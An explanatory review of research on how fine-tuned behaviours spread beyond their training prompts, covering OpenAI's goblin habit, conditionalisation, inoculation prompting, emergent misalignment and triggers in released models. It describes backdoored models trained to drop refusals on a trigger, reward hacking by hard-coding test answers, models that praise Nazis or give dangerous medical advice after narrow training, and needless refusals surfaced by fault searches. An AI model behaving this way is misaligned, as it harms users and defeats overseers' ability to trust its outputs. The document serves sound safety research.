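# How fine-tuned behaviours spread to nearby contexts, and how example blocks in a prompt switch them on

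## Fine-tuning, triggers and example blocks: the terms and one case

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards so that it answers questions, keeps to a certain tone or declines certain requests. Fine-tuning usually uses a particular kind of prompt. The resulting behaviour may later appear only with that kind of prompt, with similar prompts too, or with any prompt, and researchers only partly understand what determines which. A few worked examples at the start of a prompt can also trigger a trained behaviour.

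### The goblin case

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. A check of its verbal tics found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The figures did not look alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures increased further with GPT-5.4, and the increase was now clearly concentrated in conversations where the user had picked a personality called "Nerdy".

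Choosing Nerdy placed a fixed text, called a system prompt, before the conversation. It instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had nearly 80 times as many mentions as any other ChatGPT response.

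The prompt asks for playfulness, which explains part of this gap, but training explains more. OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward, which scored each of the model's answers to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in this audit, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

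OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. To take invented figures, if mentions go from 10 to 40 per thousand answers under the prompt, and from 1 to 4 per ten thousand without it, both rates have quadrupled, but mentions are still 100 times as common under the prompt. The habit could therefore spread beyond the prompt and remain strongly tied to it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls a behaviour conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern in the prompt than across a varied set of prompts that lack it, so a conditionalised behaviour can still appear without the pattern.

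OpenAI explains the spread partly by a feedback loop. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers that earn it happen to contain a creature. The model then writes creatures more often in its training answers. OpenAI reuses some of these answers as demonstrations in another round of fine-tuning, after which the model produces creatures more readily still. If the demonstrations no longer carry the Nerdy prompt, the habit has lost its original condition along the way. A search of the demonstration data for GPT-5.5 did find many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were there for good reason.)

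OpenAI measured the concentration of creature words in Nerdy conversations, the reward's tilt towards them and the parallel rise during training. It inferred that the Nerdy reward caused the rise elsewhere, writing that "the evidence suggests" this. It did not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would have tested the inference directly. Its figures also do not show whether the reward changed the model's general habits directly or the reused answers spread the habit. The repair does not settle the matter either, because OpenAI combined removing the reward with filtering creature words out of the training data.

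GPT-5.5 is the clearest sign that the habit no longer needed the Nerdy prompt. The model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. It had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction against mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget quotes the instruction in *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, have since reproduced the habit in small open models, where controlled comparisons are possible.

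### How fine-tuning changes a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them by demonstration. Developers collect requests together with the answers they want, and training makes those answers more probable. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, slightly simplified, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid s, x)\big]$$

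where *s* is the fixed part of the prompt, *x* the request, *y* the demonstrated answer, and *f* the probability that a model with weights *θ* gives to that answer. Only one *s* appears in the formula. The objective places no constraint on the model under any other prompt, so whatever happens there is a by-product of the changes that training made for *s*. Most of the questions about spread start from this gap.

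In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple program. Zhao and colleagues had a small model write 16 attempts at each coding problem and gave each attempt 3 points if it passed the check, plus half a point if the code compiled. Such a score covers the whole answer and does not identify the part that earned it, so rewarding a playful style could also reinforce the mention of a goblin in the same answer. Training can only reinforce answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, because only those get scored. Sometimes a model finds a way to score highly without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the visible tests but fails on any other input. Researchers call this reward hacking.

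Both methods can change all of a model's weights, but that is expensive. Many experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Most weights sit in large matrices, or grids of numbers. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, and the model then runs on

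$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank is *r*, and *α* sets the strength of the change. Zhao and colleagues use rank 32. At that rank, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

The product *BA* can change the matrix in at most *r* independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning can change it in many more. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of how to detect hidden behaviours, predicts that this difference will favour different detection methods. The difference also complicates comparisons between models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT models had all their weights fine-tuned on the company's own service, while Alibaba's Qwen models were trained with rank-32 adapters. If a GPT model and a Qwen model generalise differently, the cause could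 be the training method, the model or both.

### The parts of a chat prompt

A language model receives the messages in a chat as a single string of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Special markers divide the string into parts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running language models, begins by explaining that every such model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developers trained it for chat.

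In a worked example from Hugging Face, a marker opens the system message, which describes a friendly chatbot that always responds in the style of a pirate. Another marker opens the user's turn, a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The prompt ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, called the assistant header, and the model replies by continuing from there. The assistant header is identical in every conversation with a given model, while the system prompt varies with the product and the user's settings.

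The training context is the fixed or recurring parts of the prompts used in fine-tuning. In the goblin case, this was the Nerdy system prompt. A nearby context shares some features with the training context but doesn't repeat it, such as a system prompt for a whimsical science tutor. OpenAI calls Codex "quite nerdy", which would make a coding session a nearby context too, though nobody has measured how near it is.

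Models differ in how they handle a missing system prompt. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, receives no system turn, while the older Qwen2.5 receives a default text that names it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and calls it a helpful assistant. Such details can change results. In one experiment by Riché and Warncke, training under the Qwen default and testing under a plain "You are a helpful assistant" produced significantly less of the trained misbehaviour than using the same prompt both times.

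### Example blocks and in-context learning

A prompt may also contain an example block, a set of worked question-and-answer pairs placed before the real question. The pairs can all sit in one user turn or be written as earlier turns in the conversation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used earlier turns, with up to 128 exchanges. In each exchange, the user asks whether a given statement is something the model would say, and the assistant answers yes or no as a certain character would, such as a narcissist. After enough of these exchanges, the model answers new questions in the same character.

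This is in-context learning. The examples change the output without changing the weights, and the effect ends when the examples are removed. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights.

In a fine-tuned model, the two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose developers have trained a model to mention goblins, and someone gives it five question-and-answer pairs that mention goblins, followed by an ordinary question. If the reply mentions a goblin, the model may be following the five pairs, as any capable model might, or the pairs may have triggered what it learned in training. Running the same prompt on the model from before fine-tuning gives a baseline, because only the examples can be responsible there. It also helps to give the fine-tuned model a block that resembles the training prompts in layout or topic but doesn't mention goblins. If the reply still mentions them, the model can't have picked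 them up from the examples.

### Triggers, backdoors and activation rates

A trigger is any feature of a prompt that makes a trained behaviour much more frequent. It may be a phrase, a layout, a topic or a block of examples, and it may be unintended. For example, OpenAI's Nerdy prompt became a trigger for mentions of goblins, though nobody at OpenAI planned this.

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains a model to show only in response to a chosen trigger. One of the models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* refuses harmful requests unless the trigger is present. Its training data contain 313 harmful requests and 313 harmless ones, each once with the trigger and once without. Because the harmful request is the same in both versions, the model has to use the trigger to learn when to refuse and when to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning data have no such pairs, and whether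 a recurring phrase in them becomes a trigger depends on chance, or at least on causes that nobody chose.

To measure how often a prompt brings out a behaviour, researchers ask a model many questions under that prompt, often several times each, and calculate the share of responses that show the behaviour. This share is the activation rate. Researchers need to compare it with the rate for a model without the fine-tuning, which may also show the behaviour occasionally. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) counts a trained behaviour as present only if it meets two thresholds. Its activation rate must be above 50% on prompts designed to bring it out, and its lead over an ordinary Qwen3-14B must exceed 20 percentage points even at the low end of the confidence interval. Only seven of thirteen models that other researchers had trained to have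 hidden behaviours met both thresholds, so deliberate training does not guarantee that a behaviour will be easy to elicit.

To put a number on spread, Zhao and colleagues define narrowness:

$$\Delta = B(s) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

*B(s)* is the activation rate under the training prompt, and the sum runs over *n* other prompts, excluding any that openly ask for the behaviour. A model that mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 5% on average under the other prompts has a narrowness of 55 points. A model that mentions them in 60% of answers under every prompt has a narrowness of zero. Narrowness is also zero for a model that learned nothing, so it means little without the activation rate.

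### Emergent misalignment

Much of the research on spread goes back to an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes. The users in the data had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The test included eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Betley's team used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not arise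 from secure code or from insecure code requested for educational purposes. The purpose evident in the training text therefore seemed to matter as well as the faulty code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and also obtained it from incorrect advice in other subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but cites earlier work that found no trace of it in Qwen3-32B. Unlike the goblin habit, which reached new prompts more or less unchanged, the behaviour that appeared in new contexts was broader and worse than anything in the training data.

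### Explanations and open questions

There are three explanations of these patterns. The first, which Riché and Warncke develop, is that fine-tuning ties a behaviour to the fixed features that the training prompts share, so the behaviour weakens as those features disappear. The second is Bayesian and builds on work by Bigelow and colleagues. It treats the model as assigning probabilities to the characters that might be speaking, and holds that training and worked examples both shift these probabilities. Third, Zhao and colleagues argue that a model's default persona, the assistant character it shows when no system prompt specifies another, influences its behaviour in every context. On their account, training that alters this persona spreads widely, while training under a very different character stays local.

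Three questions help tell them apart. Does a learned trigger respond to exact words, format or meaning? When does a block of examples activate a behaviour learned in training, and when does it teach that behaviour from scratch? How do triggers differ between model families and developers?

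## The view that behaviour becomes tied to features of the training prompts

If every training prompt contains the same sentence, a model can learn to show the trained behaviour always, or only when that sentence is present. Both rules fit every training example equally well, so the data alone don't determine which one the model learns. Riché and Warncke, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, argue that models often learn something in between, and that research on how behaviour spreads does not control for this enough.

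They call the result conditionalisation, and their definition allows any pattern in the prompt, such as an instruction, an irrelevant fact about honey or the special markers around a system prompt. They note that even if the system prompt changes from one training example to the next, the model will show the behaviour less when tested without a system prompt, because the markers are missing too. They expect a similar but weaker effect when training prompts share only a meaning, such as one instruction worded in many ways.

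### How a constant pattern becomes a condition

A toy model with invented numbers shows why training might split a behaviour in this way. Let the model's tendency to show the behaviour be

$$z = b + wp$$

where *p* is 1 if the pattern is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The number *b* is the general tendency, and *w* is whatever the pattern adds. The activation rate is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before training, *b* is −4 and *w* is 0, which gives a rate of about 2% under any prompt. Training then raises *z* to 4 on the training prompts, for a rate of 98%.

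Training adjusts each number in proportion to its influence on the error. Because the pattern is in every training prompt, *b* and *w* have equal influence, and each rises by 4. Without the pattern, *z* is now 0 and the rate is 50%, so the behaviour has only partly spread. If the training prompts shared three such patterns, the rise of 8 would be split equally among *b* and three weights, and the rate without any of the patterns would be 12%.

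Varying the pattern's wording changes how the rise is split between *b* and *w*. Suppose the pattern comes in 1,000 equally common wordings, each with its own *w*. Every example adjusts *b*, but only one in a thousand adjusts any given *w*, so nearly the whole rise goes to *b*, and the behaviour appears about 98% of the time even without the pattern. In a real model the split need not be even, and wordings overlap. Still, the toy model makes two testable predictions. Training under an irrelevant fixed prompt should weaken a behaviour once that prompt is removed, and rephrasing the prompt many times during training should restore it.

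### Inoculation prompting

Most of the evidence comes from research on inoculation prompting, a method for keeping an unwanted behaviour from spreading. Two groups published it in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). Both papers deal with training data that teach something useful together with something harmful. Researchers ask for the harmful part in the training prompts, then stop asking once training is over.

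In a harmless first example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions from a standard dataset, with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters but the maths kept correct. The model then used Spanish and capitals for general chat questions too. To keep the capitals but not the Spanish, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, then removed that prompt at test time. The resulting model answered chat questions in English, still often in capitals. When the training prompt was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

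Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its tendency to write in capitals, which the team could not explain. Conditionalisation offers a reason, since the model had learned to write in capitals only from examples that included the Spanish instruction. But it doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-7B did not show the same effect.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on three data sets with the same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The data sets covered insecure code, reward hacking and odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In each case the prompt greatly reduced broad misalignment, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

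Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a skill from bad demonstrations. They trained Qwen2-7B on solutions to coding problems that returned a fixed value to pass the visible test and failed on other inputs. In the inoculated version, each training prompt asked for that kind of code. The inoculated models wrote fewer such hacks than models trained without the request. With two of the four inoculation prompts, they also solved more problems correctly than the original model, although every solution in their training data was a hack. Presumably they had learned Python syntax and how to follow the task format from those solutions. The method also reduced flattery in maths answers, toxicity in replies to Reddit posts and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

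### Two accounts of why it works

Both groups explain the effect by how the model responds to the request before any training. If the prompt already makes the model speak Spanish, Spanish answers are already likely, and there is little need for training to change the model's general habits. Wichers and colleagues write that the prompt removes "optimization pressure" to internalise the behaviour.

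*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this idea in mathematical form. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $C_0$ a neutral prompt and $C_s$ the same prompt with the request added. The request makes an answer *y* to a question *x* more likely by

$$A(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}$$

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability of the answer in the training data. The data then act like a reward of $r = \beta \log\,[q(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)]$ for that answer, where $\beta$ sets the scale and a term that is the same for all answers drops out. Training under the request instead replaces $C_0$ with $C_s$, so the remaining reward is

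$$r' = r - \beta A(x,y)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that every answer in the data is in Spanish, and that the original model gives Spanish answers a probability of 0.001 under the neutral prompt but 0.5 under the request. With $\beta$ set to 1, the reward for Spanish falls from 6.9 to 0.7. The request does not make capitals more likely, so the reward for capitals does not change.

A simpler rival account is that a fixed training prompt confines whatever the model learns to that prompt, so removing the prompt removes the behaviour. A commenter gives an early version in the LessWrong discussion *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, writing that the prompt "scopes the training, preventing it from spreading". If this were the whole explanation, the wording of the prompt would hardly matter, and removing it would weaken the wanted behaviour as much as the unwanted one.

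Riché and Warncke think inoculation prompting, when it works well, mainly affects the trait named in the prompt but also confines the other traits to some extent, so they do not choose between the accounts. The toy model can show both effects at once. If the Spanish instruction gives Spanish a *w* of 8 from the start, *z* is already 4 on the training prompts, so training leaves Spanish unchanged and its rate without the instruction stays at 2%. For capitals, *w* starts at 0, so the rise splits as before. Their rate without the instruction is 50%, about half of what it would have been if the training prompts had not included the instruction.

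Several results show that the meaning of the prompt matters. In the insecure-code experiment, Tan and colleagues compared prompts that described the misbehaviour with a placebo that was worded much like one of them but mentioned no fault in the code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless string prevented emergent misalignment. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak Spanish under the prompt "You are Bob". The same prompt then worked as an inoculation against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, which it had not done before the training. A similar prompt that linked "Alice" to capitals worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a request to avoid the programming language C#, did much worse than requests for the unwanted behaviour. Across four tests, the more strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour before training, the better it tended to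 inoculate, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

Elicitation also does not fully explain which prompts inoculate well. With Mixtral, a prompt containing a worked example of a reward hack elicited no hacking before training but still worked well as an inoculation. Three prompts that elicited a lot of flattery worked poorly. One effective prompt began with the word "Behave" and told the model to treat the user's solution as correct. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

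Inoculating without any special text is another way to separate the accounts. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to produce the unwanted trait. They kept it attached and frozen while a second add-on learned from data with both the wanted and unwanted traits, then removed it. The unwanted trait still fell even though training and test both used the ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, so a change of prompt cannot be the cause there. However, the frozen add-on is itself a constant feature of training that is absent at test, so a defender of the confinement account could still argue that the trait became tied to it, as it would to any other pattern.

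Their test with hate speech is harder for a defender of this view to explain. The inoculation prompt was fixed, but the model refused to produce the hate speech it asked for, and training with the prompt did not suppress the trait. If a fixed prompt were enough to confine a behaviour, it should have worked here. The add-ons did suppress hate speech. Methods that share the idea of supplying the trait in advance can also have quite different effects. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares inoculation prompting with a related method that pushes the model's internal activity towards the unwanted trait during training. For hallucination in Qwen3-4B, that method lowered the trait score only from 99.2 to 98.5, while an inoculation prompt lowered it to 56.3.

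### Tests across seven setups

Riché and Warncke reran and extended seven experiments from the two inoculation papers, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait. Besides inoculation prompts, they trained with irrelevant fixed prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus or a persona of a New York perfume designer, after checking that these did not elicit the traits. They also trained with thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompts, and they tried training with one neutral prompt and testing with another. The table gives their own ratings of the evidence.

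| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait | Fixed inoculation prompt weakens both traits | Unwanted trait is near its highest when training and test prompts match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong | Only when tested with no prefix |
| Spanish and all capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong | Mostly no |
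| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Coding problems with hard-coded answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Inconclusive | Moderate | Weak |

The best evidence for conditionalisation comes from an experiment with pairs of styles. Riché and Warncke trained a Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 answers that were, for instance, both French and playful, with a short prefix before each user message. In tests without a prefix, training with irrelevant prefixes had suppressed both traits as completely as training with inoculation prompts. Irrelevant prefixes do not elicit French or playfulness, so they cannot have worked by making the training answers less surprising. Their suppressive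 effect also grew with the amount of training data.

Rephrasing also had the predicted effect. In two pairs of styles, a single inoculation prompt almost eliminated the wanted trait, and using many rephrasings restored it while the unwanted trait stayed low. In other cases, the unwanted trait usually returned too. With insecure code, rephrasing cancelled the whole reduction in emergent misalignment. One reading is that these reductions had depended mostly on the fixed wording. Riché and Warncke point out that varied wording may also weaken genuine inoculation by making it harder for the model to link the request to the trait quickly.

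The results with mismatched prompts are perhaps the most awkward for other research, because nobody would think of such a mismatch as an intervention. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, replacing one bland system prompt with another between training and testing was enough to reduce measured misalignment. The reward-hacking setup gave a similar result. A study that adds a prompt in training and removes it at test also changes the prompt, so it may credit the prompt's content with an effect that any change would have had.

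Results from the Spanish and all-capitals setup go against this view. Irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more to general chat questions. They made no difference on new maths questions, which were close to the training data, because both traits were already near their maximum. The amount of training data had no clear effect. The authors call the increase surprising and do not explain it, and the toy model above predicts the reverse. In the same setup, however, a fixed inoculation prompt weakened the wanted trait. Its constant pattern alone can hardly explain this, because irrelevant constant patterns had the opposite effect.

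Irrelevant prompts also had uneven effects. In models trained on bad medical advice, a chess-player persona partly suppressed emergent misalignment but left the bad advice intact. If training tied all behaviour to the prompt, both should have weakened. A comment on the post suggests that training teaches the advice directly and the misalignment only as a side effect, which a change of prompt may disrupt first. The comparison is also not quite fair, because the experiment tested the advice on the training questions and the misalignment on new ones.

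Some of the prompts that seem to inoculate well may stop all learning. A prompt that asks for exactly the answers in the data, such as harmful medical advice, leaves the model almost nothing to learn. Riché and Warncke warn that this affects one prompt in each of the three misalignment setups. In two further variants, they added source-citing as the wanted trait, and inoculation increased source-citing, possibly because misaligned or toxic answers cite fewer sources.

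Each point in their plots comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the differences. They used weaker models than some of the original work did, and the two traits in a pair were often related. Two replications also failed. The hard-coding setup produced no significant emergent misalignment. In the Reddit setup, the original model was already more persuasive than its training data, so training made it less persuasive.

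Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, have since addressed the worries about chance and size. They trained each model three times, in six setups, with models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their training examples showed a wanted trait alongside an unwanted one, but 5% were clean, showing only the wanted trait. Ordinary inoculation adds the request to the clean examples as well, so the model never sees the wanted trait without the request. In one comparison, the team changed only the prompts on the clean examples. Giving them a standard helpful-assistant prompt preserved more of the wanted trait on average and left less of the unwanted one. Varied prompts reduced the unwanted trait further, although the size of the benefit differed between setups.

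Repeating the clean examples until they filled a quarter of training helped more. To check whether repetition alone explained this, the team repeated them equally often with the inoculation prompt still attached. That version did better than ordinary inoculation but worse than the one with varied prompts. Since the answers were identical, the prompts must account for the remaining difference. This is good evidence that the contexts in which a model is trained on a trait affect where the trait later appears. The team did not set out to test whether irrelevant prompts always confine a trait, and the result does not show that they do.

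Under either account, an inoculated model may still produce the unwanted behaviour when prompted in certain ways. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found misaligned answers in 1.2% of responses with no system prompt and in 48.1% under the training prompt.

### Varying the prefix in training and at test

If surprise drives learning, a prompt that asks for the *opposite* of the training answers should make the model learn more from them. Experiments on "window shifting" tested this with the length of answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 answers at a time, after a prefix that requested anything from a brief reply to an exhaustive one. They then tested each model under the whole range of prefixes. Let *R* be the length that the training prefix elicits from the original model, divided by the average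 length of the training answers. Let *U* be the length of the fine-tuned model's answers divided by the original model's. On average, the results roughly followed

$$U \approx R^{-1/2}$$

When the prefix would normally produce answers four times as long as those in the data, fine-tuning therefore halved the length of the model's answers. Two smaller GPT models, Llama 3.3 70B and a large Qwen3 model showed similar slopes, which supports the account based on surprise. But as conditionalisation predicts, the change was largest when the test prefix matched the training prefix, and tended to shrink as the distance between them grew. The mismatch between the prefix and the data thus determines how much the model changes, while the distance between prefixes determines how much of that change carries over.

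Training a model to give short answers to requests for very long ones made it less responsive to length instructions in general. The variation in its answer lengths across prefixes fell to 0.29 of the average length, compared with 0.81 in the original model and 0.89 after fine-tuning with no prefix. This may be why the method did not produce shorter answers than ordinary fine-tuning when the researchers asked for the shortest ones. The effect was also absent when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 100 honest solutions to coding problems, where prompts for and against reward hacking all led to much the same model.

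In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers took models with hidden objectives and fine-tuned them to admit factual errors, to see whether they would then admit the objectives too. A training prompt with an instruction to admit errors reduced admissions of the objectives, while one with a persona of "uncompromising honesty" increased them. Both prompts call for honesty, so both should have made the honest training answers less surprising and weakened the spread. The breadth of the character described in the prompt seems to have mattered, and neither surprise nor a constant pattern explains this well.

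### Released models and chunks of training data

The findings so far come from models that researchers fine-tuned for experiments. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar conditions in models that companies had already released. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach something different. A chunk often has its own format and vocabulary, and a model may learn to treat these as the cue for the behaviour the chunk teaches. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently knew the sum, but something about the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

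To find such cases, the team built a search tool called SURF. It starts from a description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt features, such as formal vocabulary or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The target model answers them, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each feature *a* the weight

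$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of a kept prompt and $A_j$ its set of features. Features with more weight appear more often in the next round. The search needs no access to the model's weights.

Of 75 prompts from each search, 52% led Haiku 4.5 to wrongly contradict a user, compared with 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Searches for needless refusals succeeded every time with four of the seven models, but only 1% of the time with Opus 4.5. Because these prompts came from a search for faults, the figures do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter them. The faults generally persisted when the prompts were reworded. The team rewrote each of the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, and failure rates mostly stayed in the tens of percent.

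The companies do not publish their training data, so the search cannot show where these habits came from. The team therefore studied Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose training data are public. A second tool, TURF, takes a faulty answer, finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that most resemble the fault, and counts which features recur in the corresponding prompts. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code in reply to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. TURF traced this to formal vocabulary, which occurred in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

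Even a small part of the training data can have this effect. Only 220 of roughly 940,000 training prompts taught Tülu 3 that Ai2 had made it, but it sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models too.

Format could also reduce accuracy. In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. Most answers in that dataset call a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the team added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50% more often, invented its output and got more answers wrong. In another test, the team gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of a data-extraction task. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed.

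These are correlations between data and behaviour, but the team also tested one cause directly. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. After training, Tülu 3 wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The team trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing them reduced the false denials, and so did adding examples that confirmed true claims in the same format. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back. Leaving out the whole dataset lowered the rate of denials further, so the matching format was not the only cause.

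In the inoculation experiments, every training prompt contained the pattern, so a model could ignore it and fit the data equally well. Tülu 3, by contrast, was trained on a mixture of chunks in which only some prompts contain the pattern, and the behaviour varies with it. Using the pattern as a cue then improves the fit, much as it does in a deliberately planted backdoor. *Chunky Post-Training* is therefore strong evidence that incidental features of prompts become triggers in practice, but weaker evidence that a pattern becomes a trigger merely because it appears in every prompt. The paper traces the habits only to supervised fine-tuning. Later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken them, and the LaTeX habit survived Tülu 3's reinforcement learning on maths problems.

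## The view that training and examples shift one belief about who is speaking

The habits in Tülu 3 depended on surface features of the prompt, such as LaTeX and formal vocabulary. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain by such features, because it appears in conversations that have little in common with the training prompts. The Bayesian account explains it by what the training answers imply about their writer. Someone who puts security holes into code without a warning is more likely than other programmers to be malicious, and malicious people give harmful answers on other subjects too. A model that has learned this pattern from human writing can fit the insecure code by making a malicious speaker more probable, which changes its answers everywhere.

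Like fine-tuning, worked examples in a prompt can make a particular speaker more probable. On this view, fine-tuning sets the starting odds and the examples add evidence. Researchers call the resulting probability the model's belief about who is speaking, though "belief" here does not imply awareness.

### The log-odds formula

Let *c* be a persona, *c′* every alternative to it, and *x* a prompt with *N* examples. Bayes' theorem gives

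$$\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} \times \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before any examples. The second is how much more likely the examples are under the persona than under the alternatives. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Bigelow and colleagues then need to know how the second term grows with *N*. They assume that every answer a character would not have given counts against that character by the same amount. If all *N* answers fit the persona, none count against *c* and all *N* count against *c′*, so the evidence should grow in proportion to *N*. Earlier experiments with long example blocks had found diminishing returns, however. To match them, the team lets the *n*th example add only $A/n^{\alpha}$, with *α* between 0 and 1. Summing over the block gives

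$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

With *b* for the prior log-odds, the whole formula is

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The probability of the persona follows an S-shaped curve as this sum grows. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting odds. Doubling odds of 1 to 1,000 raises the probability by a tenth of a percentage point. Doubling even odds raises it from 50% to 67%. Once the persona is nearly certain, doubling the odds barely changes the probability.

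The table shows an example with invented numbers. For simplicity, every example adds the same 0.8 to the log-odds, so *α* is 0.

| Examples in the prompt | Persona with a 1% prior | Persona with a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 1 | 2% | 49% |
| 2 | 5% | 68% |
| 4 | 20% | 91% |
| 5 | 36% | 96% |
| 6 | 55% | 98% |
| 8 | 86% | over 99% |

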